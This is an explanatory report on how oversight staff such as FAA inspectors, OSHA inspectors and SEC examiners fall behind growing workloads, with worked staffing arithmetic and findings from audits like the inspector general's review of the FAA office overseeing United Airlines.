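# Oversight staffing and workload growth in safety-critical organisations

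## What oversight staff do and why their numbers lag

Oversight staff check, supervise or approve the work or systems of others, and can demand a correction when they find something wrong. They include air traffic controllers, bank examiners, factory inspectors, probation officers and the teams that test AI models before release. Anyone who manages, funds or depends on such a group has to judge whether it is large enough for the activity it oversees, and that activity often grows faster than the group does.

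The aviation safety branch of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employed 7,477 people in January 2026, according to the agency's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*. They oversee 7,066 certified air operators, 1,312 approved manufacturers, some 309,000 aircraft and 1.4 million active pilots. Because they cannot check everything themselves, the FAA also authorises 8,452 outsiders, called designees, to carry out checks on its behalf.

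### Four kinds of oversight work

The effects of a shortage of overseers depend on what they do. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart in real time, so their work cannot be postponed. When too few of them are on shift, the FAA reduces traffic, and passengers notice the shortage because their flights are late. In his testimony to Congress, *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, Behm (2026), the department's deputy inspector general, cited 170 such traffic reductions at the New York radar facility between August 2021 and August 2022.

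A shortage is much harder to notice when inspections are periodic. An FAA inspector examines an airline's maintenance work at intervals, and the aircraft keep flying even if a visit is missed. Behm told Congress that a third of the inspector posts are vacant at the FAA office that oversees United Airlines, and across the agency the shortages make it hard to complete all the required inspections.

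Other overseers decide cases. A probation officer judges whether each person under supervision has kept to the conditions of the sentence, and a permit officer grants or refuses applications. When there are too few of these staff, cases wait in a queue. Pilots with certain medical conditions, for example, need an individual decision before the FAA will certify them. According to the agency's workforce plan, more than 12,300 applications were pending before a push in fiscal 2025 brought the number below 5,000, and the average wait fell that year from 166 days to 105.

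The remaining kind of work is evaluation before release. FAA safety engineers check a new aircraft design against the regulations before the agency certifies it, and an evaluation team tests an AI model before its developer launches it. This work comes in bursts, and whoever submits it usually has a launch date in mind, so a staff shortage either delays the product or, less visibly to outsiders, makes the evaluation less thorough.

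### The terms, worked through one small office

Suppose an inspectorate must visit each of 240 aircraft repair stations once a year, and each visit takes 20 hours. Its *load*, the amount of work that the overseen activity creates in a period, is 4,800 hours. Of the office's ten posts, two are vacant and two are held by trainees. The other six are held by trained inspectors, who each have a *caseload* (the number of cases, people or sites assigned to one overseer at a time) of 40 stations. Leave, meetings and teaching trainees take a third of their time, leaving an *effective staff* equivalent to four full-time inspectors. Four full-time inspectors working 1,500 hours a year each have a *capacity*, the load they can handle in the period at the required standard, of 6,000 hours. *Utilisation* is load divided by capacity, here 0.80.

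If the number of stations rises to 360 and the staff stays the same, the load becomes 7,200 hours and utilisation 1.2. The inspectors complete 300 visits. The other 60 are *backlog*, work that is due and not done. *Coverage*, the share of the overseen activity that somebody checks in the period, is 83%. The inspectors start the next year 60 visits behind and end it 120 behind. With utilisation above 1, the backlog keeps growing until the load falls, capacity rises, or the inspectors cut the time per visit from 20 hours to under 17.

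Real headcounts can also overstate effective staff, as in the invented example of ten posts and four effective inspectors. In April 2026 the FAA had about 11,000 fully certified controllers and another 4,000 in training (FAA, 2026). Roughly a thousand of those trainees had been fully certified at another facility and had to qualify again on the airspace of their new one. A transfer can therefore take an experienced person out of the effective staff without changing the headcount.

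### Why headcount lags

Oversight agencies do not control how much they have to oversee, because airlines schedule the flights and manufacturers open the factories. *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, reports that the number of FAA controllers fell from 14,007 to 13,164 between fiscal 2015 and 2025, while flights rose from 28.1 million to 30.8 million by 2024. Using the latest figure for each, that is about 17% more flights per controller. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects drug factories at home and abroad, and its list of sites grew by 14% in five years, according to Quartz's *The FDA has an inspector shortage because its lower-paid workers are bolting*, which cites an Associated Press investigation. New rules also add work, and the FAA expects its forthcoming regulation of long-distance commercial drones to bring new certification,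 approval and enforcement duties.

Funding lags this growth because Congress funds agencies a year at a time, and the case for next year's staff usually starts from last year's work. The FAA's model for inspectors and engineers multiplies the average hours staff recorded per activity by a forecast of activities. Experts then adjust the results for fast-growing segments such as drones. Inspections that nobody had time to do add no hours to the record, so a past shortage can look like low need. The FAA tries to estimate how shortfalls change what its staff get done, which should correct for some of this.

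Yearly funding can also shrink or stop. GAO found that after the automatic budget cuts of 2013, the FAA hired about 1,200 fewer controllers over three years than it had planned. The 35-day government shutdown of 2018–19 halted all hiring and training and left that year's intake about 400 short. Even a large increase in staff can come too slowly. The Federal Reserve enlarged its bank supervision staff by roughly half after the 2007–09 financial crisis, but Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, estimated that this was still too gradual for the sudden growth in the banks' size and risk.

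Staffing also lags because new overseers take a long time to hire and train. GAO estimates that it takes two to six years from the vacancy notice for air traffic controllers without experience. Of the applicants it could track from fiscal 2017 to 2022, about 4% reached the FAA's training academy, and about 43% of those who started there were neither controllers nor trainees by 2024. Some of the delay has little to do with aptitude, since candidates who needed a further psychological evaluation waited more than two years for it on average.

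Training also takes time from the experienced controllers it is meant to relieve. They supervise trainees handling live traffic, and the academy needs working controllers for part of its teaching. FAA officials told GAO that short-staffed facilities may be reluctant to release them. During the pandemic, many facilities slowed or stopped on-the-job training to protect daily operations, which delayed certification for most trainees. A hiring surge therefore reduces capacity before it adds any. The FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026 2028* reports a net gain of 568 controllers from its hiring surge and retention bonuses, and the agency expects certified numbers to rise only as the recruits finish training.

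Meanwhile, experienced staff leave, often for the industry they used to inspect. The FAA hired 338 safety inspectors in fiscal 2025 and lost 424, and it competes with private aviation companies for the same specialists. The number of FDA inspectors who check trials of new medicines fell by 20% between fiscal 2018 and 2022. Government Executive's *FDA clinical inspections are plummeting due to staffing issues* (2024) puts their attrition at around 13% and reports that inspectors attribute it to heavy travel, low pay and better offers from pharmaceutical companies. At that rate, an office of 100 has to recruit about 13 people a year to keep its numbers steady, and each replacement starts as a trainee.

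This loss of staff is worse than a constant percentage suggests, for two reasons. First, Eisenbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which the net flow of staff from banking authorities to private firms rose and fell with the economy, so supervisors are scarcest late in a boom. Second, overload drives people out, which adds to the workload of those who stay. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) lists heavy workload among the root causes of attrition among FDA investigators who inspect drug factories, along with travel, pay, insufficient training and work-life balance.

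The last cause is political. When an inspector makes a factory replace a failing valve, the benefit is an accident that doesn't happen, which is hard to use to defend a budget. *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics blog, describes the underlying problem with a simple model. A bank chooses a prudent or a risky course, and supervisors receive an imperfect signal of that choice and decide whether to intervene. The outcome also depends on chance. A prudent bank under good supervision can still fail, so a single failure is almost no evidence of whether the supervisors did their job. Similarly, a year without failures may be the result of good supervision or good luck.

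Data from many banks can separate the two. Using records of supervisors' working hours, Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that doubling the hours spent on a bank lowers its probability of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, against a baseline of 5.3%. An agency without such records can point only to its safety record. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) holds that aviation's high level of safety takes "constant vigilance" to maintain, but someone looking for savings can take the same record as proof that current staffing is ample.

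### How a small difference in growth compounds

A gap of a few points a year between growth in load and growth in staff adds up. If the load on the inspectorate with 240 repair stations grows by 10% a year and its effective staff by 2%, the load per person is multiplied by 1.10/1.02 each year, a rise of about 7.8%. After five years the factor is 1.10⁵/1.02⁵ = 1.611/1.104 = 1.46, so each inspector has 46% more load.

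| Year | Load (hours) | Capacity (hours) | Load per effective inspector (hours) | Utilisation | Backlog at year end (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,800 | 6,000 | 1,200 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 5,280 | 6,120 | 1,294 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 2 | 5,808 | 6,242 | 1,396 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 3 | 6,389 | 6,367 | 1,505 | 1.00 | 22 |
| 4 | 7,028 | 6,495 | 1,623 | 1.08 | 555 |
| 5 | 7,730 | 6,624 | 1,750 | 1.17 | 1,661 |

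For two years the office has spare capacity and no backlog, so a manager who asks for more staff has no missed visits to cite. Utilisation passes 1 in the third year, and about 83 visits are overdue by the end of the fifth. If a new inspector takes two years to train, the office would have had to recruit in the first year to prevent the backlog, while it still had spare capacity.

### Whether staff must grow with the load

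The table is based on the assumptions that the hours of work grow as fast as the overseen activity and that an inspector completes no more work in year five than in year zero. There are decent reasons to doubt both.

Economies of scale are the best-documented reason why oversight work may grow more slowly than the organisations being overseen. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that supervising a bank 10% larger requires only about 6% more resources, since much of the work does not depend on the size of the balance sheet. If the same relation held for the inspectorate and all its growth came from existing stations getting bigger, five years of 10% growth would raise the load by 33% instead of 61%, and the load per inspector by 21% instead of 46%. The saving would not apply to growth from new firms, each of which needs a first visit and its own file. Eisenbach and colleagues also estimate that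 the hours worked by Federal Reserve supervisors still rose in proportion to bank size, because the supervisors cared much more about distress at large banks.

Better targeting is another reason staff numbers lag. The FDA made about 1,700 inspections in fiscal 2019 against a list of about 4,200 drug sites, so it covered at most 40% of them. This is partly by design, according to GAO, because the FDA ranks sites by risk for routine inspections and can use reports from trusted foreign regulators in place of its own visits. Low coverage therefore doesn't prove understaffing. But when total staff time is fixed, focusing on some sites leaves less time for others. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that as the Federal Reserve moved supervisory hours towards large banks after 2008, risk fell at those banks and rose by more at small ones. Sites at the bottom of a ranking can also wait a long time.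 An Associated Press investigation, summarised by Quartz, found that the FDA had not inspected about 2,000 plants since before May 2019, although a five-year gap is supposed to make an inspection mandatory.

An agency can also get more out of the people it has. Fox News reported that the FAA says controllers spend about four hours of an eight-hour shift directing traffic, and that raising this above five could make enough staff available to meet current targets. The agency also criticised its own lack of automated scheduling. Going from four hours to five would add a quarter to capacity, if controllers can sustain it. At the growth rates in the table, this one-time gain would offset about three years of growth, and holding the ratio steady would take an improvement of nearly 8% every year.

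Technology might deliver recurring gains, provided faster checks still find what slower ones found. The FAA has sometimes responded to staff shortages by using video for inspections that would normally have to be done in person. The audit of its United office judged some of this use improper, Yamat (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Behm is concerned that the results feed into risk models that help the FAA decide where to inspect next, and that these models do not account for the greater uncertainty of remote inspections.

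## Checking whether oversight is falling behind the load

In the invented inspectorate with 240 repair stations, the work per inspector rose by 16% over two years before any visit was late. To notice such a trend in time, a manager has to choose a unit for the load, count the available staff, and plot both over several years. The manager also has to check that staff did the work recorded as complete, because an overloaded office can keep its completion figures up by doing less at each inspection.

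### Choosing a unit for the load

Hours of work are the best unit for comparing oversight with load, because overseers' time is the limiting resource. Few agencies publish hours, so outsiders usually have to count firms, sites, workers, aircraft, assets or transactions instead. These counts can move in opposite directions, in which case the conclusion depends on which one is used.

Suppose a bank supervisor has 50 examiners for 500 banks with combined assets of $2 trillion. Over five years, mergers reduce the number of banks to 400, the assets grow to $3 trillion and five examiners leave.

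| Unit | Load per examiner at the start | Load per examiner after five years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 10 | 8.9 | −11% |
| Assets | $40 billion | $67 billion | +67% |
| Estimated hours (start = 100) | 100 | 130 | +30% |

Each examiner now has fewer banks to supervise but two-thirds more assets. We can estimate the change in hours from the finding by Eisenbach and colleagues that a bank 10% larger takes about 6% more resources to supervise. The average bank has grown from $4 billion to $7.5 billion in assets, so it needs around 46% more hours. There are a fifth fewer banks, so total hours rise by about 17%, and with a tenth fewer examiners, hours per examiner rise by about 30%. This estimate is rough because the relation may not hold for a bank that nearly doubles in size, but it is probably a better guide than the number of banks or their assets alone.

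An agency with timesheets can choose its unit of workload by checking which count best predicts the hours its staff recorded on each case. An outsider can plot workload in two plausible units and be confident only if both lead to the same conclusion.

Official staffing rules can also use a poor measure of workload. At the FAA office that oversees United Airlines, four people supervise the maintenance of 521 Boeing 737s, according to AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA’s Oversight of United’s Maintenance Practices*. That number complied with the FAA's rules, but the Transportation Department's inspector general judged it "not sufficient to accomplish all required surveillance on the B737". He recommended that the FAA revise the rules to account for fleet size, which suggests that the rules had given fleet size too little weight.

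Inspectors general face the same problem when they audit government departments. Behm told Congress that the Transportation Department committed over $140 billion to grants and contracts in fiscal 2025, 16% more than the year before. The federal government was cutting its workforce at the time, so an auditor who measured load by the number of officials could have concluded that it was falling while the money to be audited grew.

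Sources can give different counts of the same unit of workload. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces safety rules in US workplaces. SAFTENG's *OSHA faces significant challenges* quotes a report by the Labor Department's inspector general that compares the number of OSHA inspectors with the nation's 11.6 million worksites. WorkCompCentral's *OSHA Faces Persistent Inspector Staffing Challenges* (2026) describes the same report but gives roughly 8 million worksites under OSHA's jurisdiction. Using the larger number makes the load per inspector 45% higher. The counts probably differ because many states run their own inspections with their own staff, so a national count of sites should not be compared with a count of federal inspectors.

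Similarly, published ratios of inspectors to workers may not count the same staff. The inspector general's figure of one inspector for every 84,000 workers, or about 12 per million, includes state inspectors. The AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation, puts the number at 5.0 per million, the lowest in at least 45 years, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. The AFL-CIO's figure is probably lower because it leaves out most or all state inspectors, not because more than half the inspectors have gone.

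There is also no standard for judging a ratio of staff to load. Whether one inspector for 84,000 workers is enough depends on how many of them work in foundries and how many in offices, how well inspectors choose which sites to visit, and how long each visit takes. The ratio is more useful for comparing an agency with its own past, provided the definitions stay the same. Even then, a worsening ratio shows only that overseers have less time per worker or site, and whether they have too little depends on the work they leave undone.

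### Counting the people who can do the work

Payroll figures can include people who are no longer working. In early 2025, 170 employees of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, accepted deferred resignation. According to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), they went on paid leave by early April and stayed on it until 30 September. A headcount taken while they were on leave would still have included them.

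The number of authorised posts overstates effective staff even more, because some posts are vacant. At the United office, 33% of authorised posts were vacant in July 2025. If the workload was right for a full office, each remaining inspector had about 1.5 times the intended load (1 divided by 0.67), before any allowance for trainees or leave. If the staffing rules had set the number of posts too low, the true shortfall was larger.

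Some vacancies matter much more than others. Broderick's *Audit Flags Nagging FAA Maintenance Oversight Issues* reports that the FAA has two inspectors to oversee United's engine operation, which handles more than 2,000 engines. One of them is due to retire in 2026. That retirement would barely change the headcount in an office of several dozen people, but it would halve the number of engine specialists. A staff count is therefore more useful if it separates staff by specialism and shows who is close to retirement.

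Temporary moves can also hide staffing gaps. During its hiring freeze, the SEC made 88 temporary promotions of up to 120 days each to fill critical posts. Each promotion left the person's old duties uncovered unless somebody else took them over.

Planned hires shouldn't count until they have finished training. The FAA plans to hire 351 safety inspectors in fiscal 2026, according to AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*. If 424 leave, as in fiscal 2025, it will still end the year with fewer inspectors than it started with.

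### Plotting both over several years

A trend can look very different depending on which two dates are compared. The Labor Department's inspector general reported that the number of federal OSHA inspectors fell 13%, from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). Business Insurance's *OSHA inspector ranks fell sharply before projected 2026 increase, agency says* gives a longer series from the agency.

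| End of fiscal year | Federal OSHA inspectors | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 750 | |
| 2022 | 892 | +19% |
| 2023 | 878 | −2% |
| 2024 | 812 | −8% |
| 2025 | 629 | −23% |

The number has fallen 16% from its 2021 level and 29% from its 2022 peak. It grew by almost a fifth between those two years, so the agency has recently managed to expand quickly.

If the two sets of figures define an inspector in the same way, OSHA lost 107 of its 736 inspectors between June and the end of September 2025. Deferred resignations might explain part of that drop, since SEC staff who took them formally left on 30 September. The two sources may also define inspectors differently, and anyone who combines series from different publications should check the definitions before reporting a collapse.

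The number of workers is the simplest available measure of the load. Outside a recession, total employment usually changes by a percent or two a year, so nearly all of OSHA's recent deterioration comes from the loss of staff. Growth in the load mattered more over a longer period. OSHA's jurisdiction doubled as its resources declined, according to *10 Facts About the State of Workplace Safety in the US*, a summary by the American Society of Safety Professionals.

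The AFL-CIO expresses the long-run trend as the time federal OSHA would need to inspect every workplace once. EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* reports that this has grown from 84 years in 1991 to 191 years in fiscal 2025. The measure is vivid but strange, because no sensible regulator would visit every workplace in turn. The figure was already 186 years in 2023, as ASSP notes, so it barely changed in the two years when OSHA lost 28% of its inspectors. Before relying on it for a recent trend, a reader should find out how the AFL-CIO calculates it and which year's data it uses.

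Probation in England and Wales is easier to follow because HM Prison and Probation Service reports every quarter how many probation officers are in post, and the Ministry of Justice reports how many people they supervise. Dividing the number of people supervised by the number of officers gives average caseload over time. This measure is crude because someone at high risk of serious violence takes far more of an officer's time than someone nearing the end of a short community sentence.

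### Separating growth in load from cuts in staff

A rising load per person can come from more work, fewer people or both. The two effects can be separated because the growth factor of the load per person is the growth factor of the total load divided by that of the staff. In GAO's figures for air traffic control, flights changed by a factor of 1.096 and the number of controllers by a factor of 0.940, so flights per controller rose by 17% (1.096/0.940 = 1.17). On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add up, growth in flights accounts for about three-fifths of that increase and the loss of controllers for the rest.

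The most recent changes at several other US agencies look different, because staff numbers fell so fast that any growth in load hardly mattered.

| Oversight staff | Period | Change in staff | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA inspectors | September 2024 to September 2025 | 812 to 629 (−23%) | Attrition and restricted hiring |
| SEC employees | October 2024 to January 2026 | 4,907 to about 4,000 (−18%) | Departure incentives and a hiring freeze |
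| Inspector general offices of cabinet departments | December 2024 to May 2026 | −19% on average | Staffing and budget reductions |

The SEC's decline was mostly deliberate. GAO found that 599 of the 871 people who left in fiscal 2025 took a voluntary departure incentive or deferred resignation. The agency could normally have replaced the other 272, who made up 5.5% of the workforce, but it had frozen hiring since the start of fiscal 2024 because of its funding. The agency as a whole lost 18% of its staff, while the division that examines investment advisers, brokers and exchanges lost 14% and the division that oversees investment funds lost 24%. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, planned to cut about 1,250 jobs in 2025, or a fifth of its workforce.

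GAO also interviewed 61 SEC employees in May and June 2025. Forty-eight raised concerns about the reductions, and 33 said that the people leaving had unique knowledge or specific expertise. GAO did not select the interviewees as a representative sample, and staff seldom welcome cuts to their own agency. Eight said that the full effects had yet to appear, which is plausible because the consequences of not starting an examination this year may not show until much later.

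OSHA's staffing decline began earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026) attributes it partly to attrition and a hiring freeze that started in January 2023, under the Biden administration. The agency's fiscal 2026 budget request then proposed a smaller staff, according to National Law Review's *OSHA’s FY 2026 Budget Justification Offers Insight Into a Much Smaller Agency* (2025). By February 2026, however, OSHA's new head was calling for the agency to fill 180 vacant inspector posts, which would roughly replace the people it had lost in the previous fiscal year.

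Inspectors general work inside federal departments, auditing them and investigating fraud and misconduct. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) finds that they issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal 2026 than the average for 2020 to 2024. The offices with the deepest staff cuts also had the steepest falls in investigative reports. The Treasury's office lost 31% of its staff and issued 55% fewer investigative reports. The figures were 28% and 54% for Education, and 25% and 59% for Housing and Urban Development.

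In all three offices, investigations therefore fell by about twice the percentage that staffing did. The Partnership attributes this to investigations being mostly discretionary, which makes them the first work an office gives up. I would treat the exact ratio with caution, because a count of reports weights an examination of one facility the same as one of a national programme. A 43-day government shutdown also fell within the six months and probably accounts for some of the decline. But the pattern suggests checking discretionary work first, since an office may cut it to protect its mandatory work for a while.

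The cause of a gap matters when judging it. If the load has grown, the agency may have failed to keep up. If a government has deliberately cut the staff, it may have decided that less oversight is enough. In that case, one should check whether it also removed some of the agency's duties, because a smaller staff with the same required inspections will fall behind regardless of the government's intent.

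### What the auditors found at the United office

The Transportation Department's inspector general began an audit of the FAA office that oversees United Airlines in May 2024, after a series of incidents at the airline, and published the results on 18 February 2026. The audit is a good example of how to check required work because the auditors looked at what inspectors had been able to see, as well as the number of inspections.

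United relies on 22 outside repair stations, in the US and abroad, for essential maintenance, and the FAA had to inspect each of them. The FAA office responsible failed to complete 8 of these inspections in fiscal 2023 and 13 in fiscal 2024, AirlineGeeks reports, so the share it missed rose from 36% to 59%. This is stronger evidence of a staff shortage than any ratio of inspectors to aircraft, because the FAA had decided that these inspections were necessary.

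Of the 273 inspections the office completed in 2024, it did 109 (40%) virtually, according to AltexSoft's *Federal Audit Says FAA Short on Inspectors for United Maintenance Checks*. FAA policy requires an office to postpone an inspection that it cannot do on site. Yamat reported that inspectors told the auditors their front-line managers had instructed them to go ahead remotely instead.

Video can work well for looking at documents, but it is a poor way to inspect a part inside an engine or watch a mechanic work. The auditors examined the reports of 33 virtual inspections and found that in nearly half, inspectors had marked at least 50% of the questions "not observable", according to Paddle Your Own Kanoo's *FAA Slammed in New Report That Found it Relied Upon ‘Virtual’ Inspections* (2026). If that sample was typical and the inspections were of similar length, inspectors left close to a quarter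 or more of the questions in virtual inspections unanswered. Across 109 virtual inspections, that is equivalent to about 26 full inspections, or a tenth of the year's total, that were recorded as done.

Broderick explains that "not observable" is meant for operational obstacles, such as a question about de-icing when the inspection takes place in summer. When there are too few staff or no money for travel, inspectors are supposed to postpone the inspection and record "resources not available", which creates a visible record of the shortage. If a manager orders a virtual inspection instead, the manager can report a completed inspection, and the shortage appears only as a large number of questions marked "not observable", as if the obstacles were operational.

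This can also distort future staffing. The FAA's staffing model relies on recorded hours, and virtual inspections involve no travel, so a year of them could lower the average time recorded per inspection. The model might then estimate that fewer inspectors are needed, even though the inspections were shorter because there were too few inspectors.

Behm warned that virtual inspections could also mislead the FAA's risk models. For example, two repair stations might each have problems on two of the 20 questions on an inspection list. An inspector who visits the first station answers every question and records both problems. An inspector who checks the second by video can answer only ten questions and records one problem. A model that counted problems would rate the second station as twice as safe and might postpone its next visit. A model that used the percentage of answered questions that revealed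 problems would rate the stations equally, but the second rating would rest on half as much evidence and omit the physical conditions that are hardest to check by video. Either way, a model that ignores this uncertainty could send scarce inspectors to the wrong place.

The FAA defended virtual inspections as a way to preserve "surveillance continuity and risk-based oversight" when resources were short. This isn't unreasonable, because a partial inspection may well find something that a postponed one would not. But the defence holds only if the records show that the inspection was partial and somebody later checks the rest. Otherwise the office misses the physical inspection and has no reminder that it is still due.

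The shortage also led inspectors to put investigations, accidents and incidents first, then routine surveillance, and to do certification only if time allowed. Responding to incidents first is natural, but the more incidents an airline has, the less time inspectors have for the routine checks that might prevent the next one.

Some of the office's problems did not come from a lack of staff. Airlines run safety management systems, which are internal programmes for recording hazards and deciding how to deal with them. FAA inspectors told the auditors that United would show them parts of these records in virtual meetings but did not allow photographs or screenshots. They said they could also view the system at United's premises but could not take records away. Some apparently did not know they had the right to request the data. More inspectors would not have solved this, which is one reason to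 examine the work itself before blaming headcount alone.

A deeper FAA review of United in 2024 found no significant safety issues. This is somewhat reassuring about the airline, but it does not show that the office had enough staff. The FAA agreed with most of the inspector general's six recommendations and promised to act on them by the end of 2026. The recommendations include a staffing plan, a clear policy on when to postpone inspections, and an analysis of trends in questions marked "not observable". Gizmodo's *Watchdog Says FAA Lacks Resources to Properly Oversee United Airlines* reports that the agency had still not fully carried out five recommendations from 2019 on the same office, which gives some reason to doubt the schedule.

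### Warning signs

The following signs can reveal a shortage before an agency admits to one. Each could have an innocent explanation, so several together are much more persuasive than any one alone.

- Required work is overdue, and the overdue share is growing. The denominator should be everything that was due under the original plan, and it helps to record how late each item is. A single bad year may have a temporary cause, such as a shutdown, but two or three in a row are harder to explain away.

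- Required work disappears from the list. The Labor Department's inspector general criticised the US mine safety agency for dropping mandatory inspection requirements at 176 mines, according to AIHA's *OIG to Audit Mine Rescue Response, Workplace Violence Efforts* (2026). An agency may have good reasons to exempt a site, for instance because it has closed. But removing sites also improves the completion rate without a single extra inspection, so a reviewer should ask for the reason in each case and recalculate the rate with the old list.

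- Remote checks replace visits. The share of inspections done remotely is a start, but the share of questions that inspectors could answer is more informative. If a remote check answers nearly everything, it may be a real saving.

- Inspectors find less per inspection. Between April and September 2025, OSHA made 20% fewer inspections than in the same months of 2024 and recorded 42% fewer wilful violations, according to statistics quoted in Mondaq's *Fewer OSHA Inspections Causing Alarm*. That works out at about 28% fewer wilful violations per inspection. Hurried or inexperienced inspectors would produce such a drop, but so would safer workplaces or a different choice of sites. OSHA's leaders had also adopted what they called a more "balanced approach", with more help for employers to comply, so this figure cannot settle the matter.

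- Findings stay open, or staff close them without checking the repair. The DOT Office of Inspector General, which audits the Transportation Department, reported in 2025 that another FAA office had left problems with SkyWest Airlines' maintenance unresolved for over four years. Its inspectors did not always recognise repeated violations as repeated. Turnover among staff and managers slowed the work, but so did delays in getting the airline's data. A good measure is the share of closed findings for which the file contains evidence of the repair, together with the number that recur within a year or two.

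- Urgent work displaces planned work. An agency can track the hours that its staff spend on incidents and complaints as a share of the total. If this keeps rising while the total stays the same, routine inspections are paying for it.

- Reports come out late. Inspectors general's reports for the second half of fiscal 2025 took 106 days to reach the public, twice the average for 2020 to 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service. The government shutdown probably contributed, and delays in the next period returned to normal on average, which makes this a weak sign unless it persists.

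### When the records are false

These signs depend on the overseers' own records, which people under pressure to meet a target can falsify. The best-known case comes from a hospital rather than an oversight agency. In 2014, whistleblowers alleged that the Phoenix hospital of the US Department of Veterans Affairs was concealing how long patients waited for care. The department's inspector general compared the official figures with the underlying records for a sample of 226 veterans. The hospital's data gave an average wait of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the investigators calculated 115.

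They also found about 1,700 veterans who were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official waiting list. Someone who audited only the list could have confirmed every entry and still missed all of them. The hospital's managers had a reason to prefer the shorter reported waits, because waiting times helped determine their awards and pay rises.

An auditor can guard against this by starting from records outside the official list. At a hospital, these might be referrals and appointment requests. At an inspectorate, they might be applications, complaints, travel claims and visitor logs from inspected sites. The auditor picks a random sample from these records and checks whether each case appears in the official system with the right date. Travel claims can show whether an inspector went to the site, and an application with no matching entry is a case missing from the backlog figures.

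## Calculating how many overseers are needed

With case counts they can trust, managers can calculate how many trained people the work requires. The standard formula divides the hours of work by the hours one person can give to it:

staff needed = sum of (cases of each type × hours per case) ÷ (case hours per person × target utilisation)

Suppose an office expects 400 routine cases a year at 20 hours each and 60 complex cases at 100 hours each. The year's casework is then 8,000 + 6,000 = 14,000 hours. A person who works 1,500 hours a year and spends 35% of them on training, meetings and administration has 975 hours left for cases. Dividing 14,000 by 975 gives 14.4 people, but only if they all have casework for every available hour. Cases arrive unevenly, and waiting times rise steeply as utilisation approaches 100%, so the office needs some slack. At a target utilisation of 85% it needs 16.9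 people, which rounds up to 17.

If only 11 of the 17 are in post, they have 10,725 case hours, enough for about 77% of the work. The unfinished work is equivalent to 33 complex cases or 164 routine ones. Reaching 77% would use every available hour, and at 85% utilisation they would complete only 65%.

The number of staff needed depends on the mix of cases as well as the total. Complex cases are 13% of this office's caseload but take 43% of its hours. If 30 routine cases became complex, the office would still have 460 cases, but it would need 20 people instead of 17.

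### Where the hours per case come from

The arithmetic is easy, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating the hours per case. Offices base this estimate on time logs, expert panels or legal minimums, each of which has its own bias.

In a time study, staff log their work for a few weeks, and analysts divide the hours by the number of cases. As with the FAA's recorded inspection hours, the average time per case is too low if staff were rushed. Suppose the 11 people in the invented office get through all 460 cases by spending 23% less time on each. A time study would then give about 15 hours for a routine case and 77 for a complex one. Using those times, the formula would give a need for 13 people, two more than the office has, when it really needs 17.

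California's legislature ordered a study of child protection workloads in Senate Bill 2030, and the study appeared in 2000. Social workers recorded their time, and experienced staff then estimated how long each service would take if done to a minimum standard and to a good one. The state's funding standard at the time was about 35 cases per worker for supervising families whose children stay at home. The study recommended about 14 for minimum practice and 10 for good practice.

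The correction makes the result less objective, because much of the gap between 35 and 14 comes from judgements about what staff should have been doing. The choice between the minimum and the good standard also changes the number of workers needed by about 40%, and a state cannot use time logs to determine which standard it should pay for.

*The Missouri Project* (2014) shows that recorded hours and expert judgement can differ widely. Public defenders, the state-funded lawyers for people who cannot afford their own, recorded an average of about nine hours on a serious felony, while a panel of experienced lawyers thought 47 were necessary. For misdemeanours, the figures were about two hours and 12. The difference probably arose partly because the defenders were overloaded and partly because the panellists set demanding standards, but the figures do not show how much each contributed. The project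 also asked defenders whether they had enough time for their work, which helps a little, although overworked lawyers have an obvious reason to say no.

Public defenders are also the best example of workload limits set without measurement. In 1973 a national commission adopted annual limits of 150 felonies, 400 misdemeanours, 200 juvenile cases or 25 appeals per lawyer. According to ABA Journal's *Data-based study offers assignment standards for public defenders*, the plan was first sketched on a cocktail napkin. Stephen Hanlon, a lawyer who has spent much of his career campaigning for better standards, says it was "informed by no data and no methodology".

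Hanlon co-wrote the replacement, the *National Public Defense Workload Study* (Pace et al., 2023), which the research organisation RAND produced with the National Center for State Courts and the American Bar Association. The team reviewed 17 earlier state studies, then consulted 33 experienced defence lawyers using the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. The table compares some of the study's results with the 1973 limits, assuming a lawyer works 2,080 hours a year.

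| Type of case | Hours per case implied by the 1973 limit | Hours per case, 2023 panel | Cases per lawyer per year, 2023 panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felony with a possible sentence of life without parole | 13.9 | 286 | 7 |
| Low-level felony | 13.9 | 35 | 59 |
| More serious misdemeanour | 5.2 | 22.3 | 93 |
| Less serious misdemeanour | 5.2 | 13.8 | 150 |

The new figures distinguish between types of felony, which is an uncontroversial improvement. Under the old limit, a lawyer could have 150 theft cases or 150 murder cases and still comply. The size of the new figures is easier to dispute, because all the panellists were defence lawyers, who would benefit from smaller caseloads, and the panel included nobody responsible for funding them. The study also did not test whether clients fare better when their lawyers spend the recommended time.

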